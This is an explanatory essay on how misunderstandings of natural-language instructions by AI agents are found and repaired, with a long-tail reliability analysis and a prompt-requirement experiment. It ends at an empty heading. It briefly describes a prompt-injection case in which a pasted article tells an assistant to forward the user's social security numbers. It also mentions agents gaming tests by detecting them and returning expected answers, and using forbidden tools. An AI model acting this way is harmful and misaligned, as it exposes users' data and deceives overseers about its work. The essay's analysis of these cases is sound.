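# How AI systems' misunderstandings of natural-language instructions are found and repaired

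## What counts as a misunderstanding, and how one is found and repaired

An AI system misunderstands an instruction when it tries to comply but acts on a reading that the person giving the instruction did not intend. This can happen even when the system follows the instruction to the letter. Developers and users tend to find misunderstandings one at a time, after a bad result. They repair each one by rewording the request, writing a rule, adding a check in code or training the system further. Finding and repairing misunderstandings matters most when AI systems write software or act on long descriptions of what somebody wants, because an early misreading can affect everything built on it.

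This difficulty predates today's AI systems. The computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores illustrated it in a 1986 book with a short exchange. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told "yes". They look inside, find none and ask where it is. The reply is "In the cells of the eggplant." The eggplant does contain water, and nothing in the wording of the question rules that answer out, but it is the wrong answer to give a thirsty person.

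*The purpose of meaning*, an essay on the website Meaningness, puts the same exchange in other settings. In a laboratory, where the asker wants to store a chemical that traces of water would degrade, the remark about the eggplant is a useful warning. Two people lost in the desert who find an eggplant bush growing in an abandoned refrigerator would also welcome the remark, because they need water. The right answer depends on why the person is asking, and nobody could list in advance every circumstance that might affect it.

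### Why requests leave so much out

An asker can't prevent every misunderstanding by wording a request more carefully, because the list of things to forbid would be endless. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026), which proposes a measure of the gap between what people ask of an AI system and what it does, gives the example of a friend who goes to get you coffee. The friend will not bring back raw beans or take a cup from a stranger, even though you never forbade either.

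People can be brief because they share a background. In Winograd (1987), *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work*, the one-word message "Noon?" is a complete invitation between two colleagues who often have lunch together. The paper also describes a hospital ward where an observer noticed that some of a patient's medicines were missing from the medicine cards. The nurse was unworried because everybody knew that the patient was to have them, and the entries were missing only because he had spent some days in intensive care. A newcomer relying only on the cards might well have withheld the drugs.

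People fill gaps in an instruction from context, or they ask. Winograd says that each party to a request attaches its own "conditions of satisfaction" to the words. The listener agrees to the request, does the work and reports that it is finished, and the requester accepts or rejects the report. If their conditions differ, they find out through a question beforehand or a rejection afterwards.

AI companies want their systems to interpret requests as a sensible listener would. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith say requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while one who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want its content changed. They also describe standards that users might not mention even when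 asked about their goals, such as staying in the programming language they are already using. A system that relies on asking questions can miss these standards, because it has to notice that something may be missing before it can ask about it.

Clarifying questions also have drawbacks. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of intended behaviour, OpenAI tells its models to assume that users want roughly what a reasonable person would want, and to skip trivial questions. Too many requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically. Where the intent is unclear and a mistake would be hard to undo, OpenAI prefers a cautious proposal. For instance, an assistant asked to delete old promotional emails should offer to archive them instead, so that the user can get them back.

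### Four failures that look alike

Many bad results have causes other than misunderstanding. An assistant that deletes every file when a user writes "clean up my desktop", an example from OpenAI, has misunderstood. An assistant that uses a tool its user has plainly forbidden has disobeyed, and Schneier and Raghavan mention research in which AI systems under pressure did this. If a user clearly asks for the third quarter's figures and receives the second quarter's, the system lacked skill. In what security researchers call prompt injection, a third party manipulates the assistant into following planted instructions instead of the user's. For example, a user might paste in a web article and ask for a summary, and the article might end with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger.

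OpenAI instead groups misunderstanding with manipulation, as ways of pursuing the wrong objective, and treats "execution errors" separately. This is reasonable in a catalogue of risks but less helpful for repair, because the remedies differ. A fuller description of the task will not stop an agent from ignoring a clear ban or following an instruction planted in a web page.

In practice, misunderstandings can be hard to tell apart from other faults. Askell and Carlsmith discuss the request "edit my code so the tests don't fail". A test is a small program that checks whether another program gives the right results, and a system can satisfy the request by writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers. If the system took passing the tests to be the whole aim, it misunderstood. If it had already concluded in its reasoning that the user wanted working code and took the shortcut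 anyway, the fault is not a misunderstanding, but the resulting code could be identical. Any count of misunderstandings therefore depends on someone's judgement of what the system was trying to do.

Misunderstandings also vary in size. Bringing hot coffee instead of iced coffee is a small one. A misunderstanding is large if its result is far from what the user wanted or hard to undo, as when Schneier and Raghavan's imaginary agent buys a coffee plantation.

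### Ambiguity, omission and conflict

The instruction itself can be defective in different ways. A word can have two readings. In an example of Winograd's, a doctor's order for Tylenol may or may not permit the generic equivalent, depending on hospital practice and local regulations. An instruction can also be underspecified, meaning that it omits a requirement and several incompatible results would satisfy its words. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a collection of technical tasks for testing AI systems. If a task calls for a script without specifying where to save it, and the automatic grader looks in one particular place, an agent can write a good script and fail. Finally, two instructions can conflict, as when the developer of a tutoring program tells the model to give only hints and the student tells it to solve the problem.

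Choosing one meaning resolves an ambiguous word, and adding the missing fact fills a gap, but conflicting instructions need a ranking. OpenAI ranks its own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Between instructions of the same rank, the later one takes precedence. If a developer tells an AI tutor to give hints and a student asks for the full answer, the student gets hints.

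Researchers who test coding systems create these defects on purpose. *ClarEval* (2026) takes clear programming problems and removes the goal, omits necessary constraints or substitutes vague terms. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) notes that an unclear requirement in a small task usually affects one function or patch, but in a program built from scratch it can affect the architecture, the interfaces and how developers test the result. *SWE-Clar* (2026), in which an agent questions a simulated client and then builds the software without further guidance, therefore requires the agent to settle basic matters such as how a user will start the program and what its inputs and outputs are.

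### The cycle of discovery and repair

Suppose a programmer is working with a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a software project as instructed. The programmer types a prompt, or text instruction, telling the agent to "remove the unused settings". The agent searches the project, finds a settings file that nothing else in the project refers to, and deletes it. But a backup program outside the project read that file every night. The next morning the programmer notices that the backup has failed, guesses that the agent never looked beyond the project, adds a sentence to the prompt, restores the file, and runs the request again. This time the agent leaves the file in place, and the programmer moves on to other work.

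Companies follow much the same process. Anthropic's engineers write that teams without automated tests "wait for complaints, reproduce manually, fix the bug, and hope nothing else regressed". A regression occurs when an old failure returns, or good behaviour is lost, after a change. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) of OpenAI call the company's rules for its models a living document, which grows as staff collect feedback and find new cases that need a rule.

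Each step can go wrong, starting with noticing the misunderstanding. Winograd observes that people often assume satisfaction when some time passes without a complaint, so a misunderstanding that nobody notices counts as a success and nobody repairs it. Developers can look for signs other than complaints. OpenAI, for example, uses AI models to search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsens, and to judge whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. This will catch irritation, but it seems less likely to catch cases where the user is pleased with a program and hasn't noticed that it is wrong.

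The programmer then guesses at the cause and may guess wrong. A successful retry is weaker evidence for the guess than it looks, because the same agent can behave differently each time it is given the same prompt. Suppose the misreading occurs in one run out of four. A single retry will then succeed 75 percent of the time even if the change did nothing. The programmer would need eleven clean runs in a row to bring the chance of being fooled below 5 percent (0.75 to the eleventh power is about 0.04), and few programmers with a deadline do that many.

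Anthropic advises keeping failed cases as tests. A team can start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures and rerun them after every change, expecting nearly all of them to pass. These tests guard against the return of known failures but don't check for others.

### Where the change can go

The programmer with the broken backup could have made the repair in several places. The choice of place affects how many future requests the repair applies to and how firmly it constrains the system.

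- In the prompt, the programmer can add "check whether anything outside the project uses a file before you delete it". This affects the request at hand.
- In an instruction file, the same sentence applies to every later session. An instruction file is a text file of standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that a coding agent receives at the start of its work. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that the model treats these files as context and that nothing enforces them. A team can also attach a rule to certain folders, as Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* explains, so that the agent loads it only when it reads files there.
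- A check in code can block the deletion whatever the model decides. In Claude Code such a check is a "hook". It is the firmest repair, but somebody has to state the forbidden action precisely enough for a program to recognise it.
- Further training can change the model itself, and so reach every user. Only those who can train the model have this option, and they control the result less exactly than a line of code.
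- A product default can make the mistake cheap, for example by moving deleted files to a recoverable folder unless the user chooses otherwise.

A repair in any of these places may treat only a symptom. Winograd imagines a hospital computer that records each patient's diet as one item from a fixed list, such as "no salt" or "diabetic". When a doctor wants to limit cholesterol as well, the staff add a low-cholesterol version of every diet. Adding a high-potassium option would double the list again. Each addition solves the immediate case but leaves the underlying fault, which is that the designers treated a diet as a single choice when it combines several independent ones.

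### The long tail

OpenAI does not expect the cycle of finding and repairing misunderstandings to end, though it eventually would if there were only a few dozen kinds. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), real use contains "a long tail of contexts and edge cases that only show up at ...", which no training process can fully cover. In a long tail of failures, a great many kinds are each rare but together make up a substantial share of the total. The figures below are invented and describe a system that fails on 1 percent of its instructions.

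| Kind of failure | Number of kinds | Failures of each kind per 100,000 instructions | All failures per 100,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 5 | 100 | 500 |
| Occasional | 50 | 6 | 300 |
| Rare | 2,000 | 0.1 | 200 |

Five repairs remove half of the failures, and fifty more remove most of the rest. A team that perfectly repaired every kind of failure it met in 100,000 instructions would almost certainly have fixed all the common and occasional kinds, but only about 190 of the 2,000 rare ones. Over the next 100,000 instructions, it should expect about 180 failures, all of kinds it had not seen before. The residual failure rate, which is the chance that the next instruction triggers a failure nobody has yet found and repaired, would be about 0.18 percent, down from 1 percent. Whether that is low enough depends on how many of the remaining failures are serious, such as a deleted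 database, rather than minor, such as a wrong folder name.

The arithmetic assumes that each repair removes one kind of failure and affects nothing else. In practice, a repair might prevent other failures too. For example, a model that has learned to check before deleting a file might also check before overwriting a database, without having been trained to. But Anthropic's engineers describe teams for whom fixing one failure creates others. The value of the whole process therefore depends on whether repairing the misunderstandings people have seen makes the ones they haven't seen rarer.

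## Why repairing failures one by one may leave the rare ones

In 2020 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued that repairing the failures people have seen does little about the ones they haven't. Rohin Shah, who wrote a research digest called the Alignment Newsletter, disagreed in the comments on two of Wentworth's posts. Neither offered experiments, and both wrote before coding agents were in common use. But much of their disagreement is about how much the rare failures add up to, which anyone can calculate for an assumed mixture of failures.

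### From a wish to an action

Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment as Translation*, imagines that computing power and data have become free, so software could predict the physical world molecule by molecule. Somebody would still have to specify a goal, and people's goals concern things like trees and houses, which a molecular model need not represent as distinct objects. So somebody or something has to translate the goal from human terms into the machine's terms. Programmers have always done this themselves, which Wentworth compares to translating English into Korean by hand.

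Developers could try to have the machine translate their wishes itself. They could show it examples, but it would fill the gaps between them in its own way, which may not be ours. They could reward it for good results, but recognising a good result may be no easier than stating the wish. Or they could ask it to work out what people mean. Wentworth expects this to happen eventually but thinks it is circular, because the request "work out what I mean" also needs translating. He pictures Korean speakers watching an English speaker point at trees and say "tree", when nobody has managed to tell them that they are supposed to be learning a language. Nothing else will work until they understand that, after which examples can teach them the rest.

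Today's language models have weakened this part of the argument. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and evidently a model that can follow Askell and Carlsmith's advice about reading requests sensibly understands much of what people mean. One commenter raised a similar objection at the time, that an AI might think in terms of trees and houses just as people do. Wentworth replied that this helps only as far as the AI's concepts match ours. That leaves a narrower claim, that AI and human concepts agree nearly everywhere but differ in places nobody can list beforehand.

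Engineers call such places corner cases, meaning situations in which several unusual conditions coincide. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Wentworth argues that each combination goes wrong in its own way, so fixing one doesn't fix the others. For example, the coding agent that deleted a settings file because it never looked outside the project now has a rule about checking before a deletion. The rule will protect other files, but it won't necessarily stop the agent from renaming a database column that an outside reporting tool reads once a quarter. A human colleague who had caused the same accident would probably think of that risk.

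### The insurer and the self-driving car

Wentworth's second post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?* (2020), illustrates the argument with a fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month. It pays out around N million dollars every N^1.5 months, which means about $5 million once a year (every 11 months or so) and $25 million once a decade (every 125 months). Wentworth's answer for the company's expected profit in a random month is minus infinity.

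That answer is correct only if N^−1.5 is the probability density of the claims, meaning the relative likelihood of a claim of almost exactly N million. The average claim is then the integral of N × N^−1.5, which grows without limit. But if claims start at $1 million, this density also implies a claim of $25 million or more every five months on average, rather than once a decade. A more natural reading is that N^−1.5 is the chance that a month's claims reach at least N million. The density is then 1.5 × N^−2.5, and claims average $3 million a month. The company's average loss is then finite, but at half a million dollars a month it will still ruin the company.

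In Wentworth's story, the insurer then starts preventing each kind of big fire after it has happened once. Over some decades this eliminates 95 percent of the fires, including nearly all the disasters that used to happen every year or every decade, but Wentworth still puts the expected profit at minus infinity. On the finite reading, however, claims above $25 million account for only $0.6 million of the $3 million monthly average, so a company that had prevented every smaller fire would be making $1.9 million a month. The example therefore supports the conclusion only if the tail is heavy enough, and Wentworth's figures don't establish whether it is.

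Several commenters objected that no insurer can owe an unlimited sum. One calculated that the company would owe at most $10 billion, if every insured building burned down at once, and concluded that it would be profitable. A ceiling makes the loss finite on either reading, but on the milder reading it only lowers the average claim from $3 million to $2.98 million, which isn't enough to make the company profitable. Wentworth agreed that single losses usually have a limit. He wrote that long tails cause trouble because many unrelated rare events, each with a limited loss, are frequent when taken together. He made an exception for risks to human survival, where one event is enough.

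After that concession, the argument depends on the example of the self-driving car. A car that needs a human to step in on one trip in a hundred is safe 99 percent of the time but of little use as a driverless car. Its engineers drive it around and fix whatever goes wrong. Once they have fixed the easy faults, Wentworth supposes, many of the rest come from interactions among half a dozen subsystems. With 100 subsystems, he counts 100^6, or a trillion, possible places for a problem. That figure counts the same six subsystems once for every order they can be listed in, and it allows a subsystem to appear more than once. There are about 1.19 billion ways to choose six different subsystems out of 100, some 840 times fewer, but making that many repairs at a thousand a day would still take more than 3,000 years.

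A count of possible faults doesn't measure how likely they are, though. If all 1.19 billion together caused one accident in ten million trips, few people would mind leaving them in. One commenter noted that the cars of the day failed in much simpler ways, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Wentworth answered that engineers with problems like that hadn't yet started on the long tail of rare failures. He may have been right, but his answer doesn't settle how often those rare failures would occur in total once the common ones were fixed.

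He also suggested that preventing the medium-sized fires makes matters worse because those fires serve as warnings. Another commenter noticed that this is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If the kinds of failure are unrelated, the frequent ones never gave warning of the rare ones. A weaker version of his claim seems plausible for AI systems, since people who seldom see an agent fail may stop checking its work.

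### Shah's replies

Shah preferred to make errors easier to stop or reverse. In the comments on *Alignment as Translation*, he proposed an undo button and a system that acts slowly enough for people to stop it when it begins to do something odd. He guessed that this would eliminate about 95 percent of the problems with an acceptable loss of speed, and users could loosen the restrictions task by task as they came to trust the system. Wentworth thought the burden would be greater, because the system would have to act slowly enough for a person to double-check it, and people may not understand what they are looking at well enough to intervene. He also expected the last 5 percent of problems to hold most of the value and most of the risk. Both men were guessing at these percentages. Whether a coding agent's error can be undone depends heavily on the action. Programmers can restore past versions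 of their files in seconds, but they can't unsend an email to ten thousand customers.

Shah also hoped that a system with 95 percent of its problems removed could help to design one with 99 percent removed, and so on until the remaining risk was negligible. Wentworth doubted that the process would get that far. He thought a system that captures only a tenth of the value might help its makers reach 96 percent, and the next one 96.5. He added that a dictionary that is 95 percent accurate doesn't help you find the 5 percent that is wrong. Shah replied that you find the errors by trying things and checking whether the system did what you wanted. But such trials seldom include the rare cases, and the results look fine until one comes up. Shah said that he still had the opposite intuition to Wentworth's, but no good arguments for it.

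Both men used the software industry as evidence. Wentworth had claimed that people "basically never" get highly reliable complex software by starting with something buggy and fixing problems until they stop. Shah pointed to the technology giants, which in his view work this way and make a great deal of money. Wentworth agreed that their products are full of bugs, but said that lawsuits would have closed the companies years ago if even one in a hundred of those bugs killed somebody. His counterexample was Knight Capital, once the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. By his account, in August 2012 somebody accidentally connected a component that generated random test orders to the real market. The company fixed the mistake in about 45 minutes but still went under, because repairing a failure after it first occurs doesn't help if the first occurrence is fatal.

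Shah then offered a framing that Wentworth preferred to his own, in which a product often becomes valuable only when its failure rate drops below some threshold. For example, Shah supposed that a failure rate of 0.1 percent might win 1 percent of the possible market, 0.01 percent might win half of it, and 0.001 percent nearly all. The threshold is usually lower than people expect, but it differs between uses, and in some of them testing and fixing will reach it. Whether repair can reach the threshold is a more useful question than whether it can ever remove all the rare failures, because one can ask it about a particular agent doing particular work.

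Shah's remaining argument was that a capable AI system should be able to generalise, or apply what it has learned to new cases, as people do. People given an unfamiliar task soon manage it without many mistakes, or at least know when the risk of a mistake is too high. Wentworth thought there was a strong chance that AI systems would do the same in practice, but that nobody had a model to predict when they would fail. The two disagreed less about plain misunderstandings than the length of their exchange suggests. Shah thought people could remove the danger of an AI competently working against them, but he also thought it quite likely that AI systems would go on making "dumb mistakes", perhaps bad enough to cost lives.

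### How fast the failure rate falls

A short formula captures most of what they disagreed about. Suppose failures of kind i occur on a fraction pᵢ of instructions, and a team repairs each kind perfectly the first time it appears. A kind remains unrepaired after n instructions only if none of them triggered it, and the chance of that is (1 − pᵢ)^n. If it does remain, it spoils the next instruction with probability pᵢ. Multiplying the two and adding up over all kinds gives the expected residual failure rate:

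R(n) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^n

After n instructions, the kinds that contribute most to this sum are those with a probability of about 1 in n. Much more frequent kinds contribute almost nothing because the team has almost certainly met them already, and much rarer kinds contribute almost nothing because they hardly ever happen. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield (1996) derived the equivalent expression for software in continuous use and used it to set an upper limit on the expected failure rate. After a usage time t, a single fault can add at most 1/(et) to that rate, where e is about 2.718, so N faults can add at most N/(et), whatever their individual rates. They compared this limit with records from an experiment on three programs with 31 distinct faults in total, and most of the observed times to failure were longer than the minimum the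 limit implied.

A system might have 10 kinds of failure that each occur once in 1,000 instructions, 1,000 kinds that each occur once in 100,000, and 100,000 kinds that each occur once in 10 million. Each group affects 1 percent of instructions, so the failure rate before any repairs is 3 percent.

| Instructions so far | Expected repairs | Residual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00% |
| 1,000 | 26 | 2.36% |
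| 10,000 | 205 | 1.90% |
| 100,000 | 1,637 | 1.36% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,526 | 0.90% |
| 10,000,000 | 64,222 | 0.37% |

The first 205 repairs lower the failure rate by 1.1 percentage points. The next 10,000 or so lower it by another 1.0, so each reduces the rate by about a fiftieth as much as an early repair. The rate does keep falling, unlike in Wentworth's description of fixing problems for millions of hours without making a dent, but each tenfold increase in experience lowers it by only about half a percentage point. After a million instructions, the team has met fewer than one in ten of the rarest kinds of failure, and these now account for practically all the failures that occur. Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling on the failure rate is no help at that stage, because with 101,010 kinds it comes to 3.7 percent, higher than the rate at the start. At 10 million instructions, the ceiling almost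 exactly matches the actual rate.

The team reaches rare failures sooner if one repair also removes related kinds. Suppose the two rarer groups come in families, and repairing one member repairs the whole family. A family of 100 equally likely kinds turns up 100 times as often as any one member, so the team finds it that much sooner.

| Kinds removed by one repair | Residual rate after 10,000 instructions | Residual rate after 1,000,000 instructions |
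|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90% | 0.90% |
| 10 | 1.36% | 0.37% |
| 100 | 0.90% | 0.00005% |

If each repair fixes a family of 100 failures, about 1,020 repairs reduce the failure rate to roughly one in two million instructions. If each repair fixes only one failure, the system still fails on nearly one instruction in a hundred after ten times as many repairs. Wentworth's claim that a patch for one corner case doesn't fix the others implies families of one, while Shah's expectation about generalisation implies large families. Determining the size of the families requires experiments on whether a repair carries over to new cases.

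The formula is also optimistic in assuming that somebody notices every failure and that people keep asking for the same mixture of things. If a fault must cause d failures before anyone corrects it, Bishop and Bloomfield's ceiling on the failure rate is d times as high. If people notice only one failure in five in the three-group example, a million instructions have the same effect as 200,000 with every failure noticed, and the residual rate is 1.1 percent instead of 0.9. When users start a new kind of work, most of the earlier experience doesn't apply to it, and Bishop and Bloomfield expect the failure rate to jump and then decline again.

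### What a clean record can show

A team repairing failures one by one doesn't know how likely each failure is. It has to judge from its own record, and a record without failures is weaker evidence that the system is reliable than it seems.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent instructions all succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the rate were any higher, n successes in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. At this confidence level, it takes about 300 instructions without a failure to put the rate below 1 percent, and about 3 million to put it below one in a million.

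Such numbers can influence a requirement, as they did for the software that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, recounts that the original requirement was for the software to fail on fewer than one in 10,000 of the occasions when it was needed. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, and people doubted that anyone could demonstrate such a low failure rate. A new analysis of the whole reactor found that one in 1,000 would be enough, which needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

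The rule holds only if the trials resemble real use, are independent of one another and all involve the same system. A repair changes the system, so it breaks the last condition. Mills (1993), in *Zero-Defect Software*, takes the strict view that the test count restarts from zero after any correction. By that standard, a team never builds up a long test record if it edits its instruction file every week or if its supplier keeps updating the model.

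A team can estimate the combined probability of all the kinds of failure it hasn't yet seen by dividing the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once by the number of instructions. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. The team needn't know how many kinds exist or how likely any of them is. The estimate follows from the same reasoning as the residual rate. The chance that kind i appears exactly once in n instructions is n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)^(n − 1). Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives the residual failure rate after n − 1 instructions.

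In the three-group example, 10,000 instructions with no repairs would produce about 300 failures of about 205 kinds. About 190 of those kinds would have appeared once, and 190 divided by 10,000 is 1.9 percent, as in the table. But a team that repairs every kind as soon as it appears sees each kind only once, so it would divide 205 by 10,000 and get 2.05 percent. That is the average rate at which new kinds appeared over the whole period, which is higher than the rate at the end. To use the method correctly, the team has to log failures for a while before repairing them, or rerun the old instructions on the unrepaired system.

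Like the rule of three, the Good-Turing estimate assumes that instructions are independent and drawn from an unchanging mixture, and that someone notices every failure. It also requires sorting failures into kinds consistently, which is hard with misunderstandings. A reviewer might group the deleted settings file and the renamed database column as "ignored users outside the project", or might treat them as separate kinds. The estimate is based on the number of kinds seen exactly once, so the two failures add two to that number if they are separate and nothing if they are grouped. It makes sense to group failures that a single repair would cover, but the team may not yet know which ones those are. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures would be.

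### The record of ordinary software

Makers of ordinary software have been collecting evidence for decades on how heavy the tail is in practice. In a much-cited 1984 study, Ed Adams of IBM examined every failure reported over several years in nine of the company's most widely used products and traced each one to its origin. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) summarises his data. The table below gives averages for the nine products, whose individual figures were very similar.

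| Years of use before one user meets the fault, on average | Share of all fixes | Share of the failures a typical user would see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The two most frequent classes account for 1.4 percent of the fixes and 53.7 percent of the failures. The two rarest account for 61.6 percent of the fixes and only 2.9 percent of the failures. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, also conclude from Adams that a small proportion of the faults in a system causes most of the failures in use.

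This helps anyone who repairs failures as they appear, because the frequent faults appear first. It also means that IBM's tail was much lighter than the one in the three-group example. For rare faults to matter as much as common ones, there must be ten times as many faults in a class that is ten times rarer. In the IBM data, there were only about three and a half times as many. The true tail was probably somewhat heavier than the table suggests, because Adams could classify only faults that somebody had run into, and the rarest were the most likely to have been missed.

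Reaching a very low failure rate still takes many repairs. Fixing the most frequent 9 percent of these faults would remove about 85 percent of the failures, but removing 99 percent would require fixing two-thirds of the faults, all but the rarest class. These percentages also give all failures equal weight, regardless of severity. Cobb and Mills calculate from them that tests drawn at random from expected use raise the average time between failures about 21 times as effectively as tests designed to exercise every path through a program. That average doesn't reflect how much a user loses when a 5,000-year fault destroys a database. Among 5,000 customers, each such fault would be expected to strike about once a year.

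Misunderstandings may not follow IBM's pattern. IBM's programs accepted inputs in forms that their designers had specified, whereas people can ask a coding agent for anything they can put into words, so rare failures probably make up a larger share of misunderstandings. But an agent can sometimes learn a general lesson from a correction, which a 1980s database program could not.

Adams also found that fixes cause faults. Mills, drawing on his work, says that correcting one fault introduces another at least 15 percent of the time. Cobb and Mills report that in most cases Adams traced the cause of a failure to an attempt to fix an earlier one. Both statements can be true if the faults introduced by fixes cause failures unusually often. At 15 percent the process still converges. If every repair, including repairs of newly introduced faults, has that chance of adding one new fault, the total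 number of repairs rises by about 18 percent. If each repair added one or more faults on average, the work would never end. Mills mentions a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that more than 50 programmers worked on for over two years and that IBM never released because nobody could debug it.

Most of the benefit of fixing faults came from removing a small number of frequent ones early in a product's life. After that, Adams thought, a typical customer would generally do better to wait until a rare fault troubled them before installing a fix, since the fix could cause new problems. The same reasoning applies to a long list of rules for an AI agent, each prompted by a single incident, if new rules sometimes spoil behaviour that was fine before.

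Aircraft controls are an extreme case. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems required to have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy of such a system until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies in parallel until one failed would still take 114 years.

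Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then asked whether finding and removing bugs could shorten the wait. They used results from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which testers removed bugs one by one from six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent at the first step to 0.08 percent at the sixth. A line fitted to these results implies that each repair cuts the failure rate to about a quarter of what it was, a much larger reduction than in the three-group example. But the wait for the next bug to appear also grows about fourfold with each repair, so the method is still hopeless for aircraft. The program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the corresponding wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

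Those numbers assume flight software that receives ten inputs a second, any of which could cause a failure. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for the same target. A coding agent receives instructions far less often than a flight computer receives inputs, and most of its users would accept a failure rate much higher than one in a billion. But Butler and Finelli also note that testers have to decide whether each answer is correct. When the instruction is in ordinary language, a person can take longer to check the result than the agent took to produce it.

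Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a wider range of evidence, including records of repair, long failure-free tests, back-up designs and good engineering practice. Each kind of evidence became insufficient as the requirements grew stricter. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these were often still several orders of magnitude short of what some real applications needed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought the conclusion still held 18 years later. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt was no longer the number of tests but whether the test equipment and the means of judging the answers could be trusted. They also complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, which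 they had never proposed because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can gather about it.

Reliability is much easier to measure for software with modest requirements. Littlewood judged that engineers can usually estimate it accurately from a program's history of failures and repairs, and can check whether to trust the estimates. But they can't be certain whether the latest fix worked, or how often the fault it targeted would have caused further failures.

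## Experiments with incomplete and ambiguous instructions

Researchers can test how a language model handles an incomplete instruction by removing important information from a complete one and comparing the results with and without it. Failure records from ordinary software can't show this. Because the researchers know what they removed, they can count how often the model supplies it anyway, which is impossible for an everyday request whose author never noticed the gap.

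### Requirements left out of a prompt

A developer who builds a product on a language model writes one prompt that governs the replies to thousands of customers. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied three such products: an explainer of program code, a travel adviser and a writer of product descriptions for an online shop. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each. Some came from other people's published prompts. A language model generated the rest by listing what could go wrong and examining the outputs of smaller models. Three people then reviewed the candidates, and a requirement stayed on the list if at least one of them considered it important.

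Each test prompt stated ten of a product's twenty requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each requirement, either a short program or a language model acting as a judge checked whether the output met it. On a sample that people also judged, the model judges agreed with them 95.6 percent of the time.

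Leaving a requirement out lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1 percent of cases, the model still met the unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The judges' error rate, about 4 percent, is larger than the 2 percent of failures this cut-off allows, so cases near it could be misclassified. The share of cases meeting this cut-off was highest, at 70.7 percent, for formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary. Yang and colleagues think that suppliers train such habits into their models because nearly everyone wants them. The share was 22.9 percent for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances.

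Developers seem to be poor at judging which requirements they need to state. Models reliably met 65.2 percent of the requirements taken from published prompts even when the prompt omitted them. Much of the text in real prompts evidently covers things the model would have done anyway.

Compliance also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when a requirement was unstated, so a change elsewhere in the prompt could reduce compliance. A model update could do the same, even if the developer changed nothing. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama, and found that compliance with 5.9 percent of unstated requirements fell by more than 20 points after an update, almost twice the share for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim.

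### Why rare failures hide in conditional requirements

A reminder about visas matters only to customers travelling abroad, so a developer who tests the travel adviser on domestic trips will never notice if it is missing. The failure rate of a conditional requirement is the frequency of its condition multiplied by the chance that the model then overlooks it. If the condition is rare, the failure rate can be very low even when the model often overlooks the requirement in cases where it applies.

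Suppose that 100 separate conditions each apply to one customer in 1,000, and that the model misses each of them half the time. Each condition then causes a failure in only one reply in 2,000, but together they cause failures in about one in 20. A developer who reads 30 replies should expect to find one or two failures, and repairing those leaves 98 or 99 conditions unrepaired. Unless one repair covers many conditions, the same long-tail problem occurs within a single product.

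These failures are also hard to spot by reading the output. An itinerary without a visa reminder still looks fine. Yang and colleagues mention other requirements that trial and error tends to miss. One is to keep the suggested sights close together, which a reader can't check without a map. Another is never to suggest a dangerous activity. Violations may be rare, but one is enough to hurt somebody.

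Their experiment couldn't detect very rare failures either. With 100 test examples per product, even a perfect score would only put the failure rate below about 3 percent, by the rule of three. The 41.1 percent figure is therefore good evidence of what models usually do when an instruction leaves something out, but it can hardly be used to estimate failures that occur once in 10,000 requests.

### The cost of stating everything

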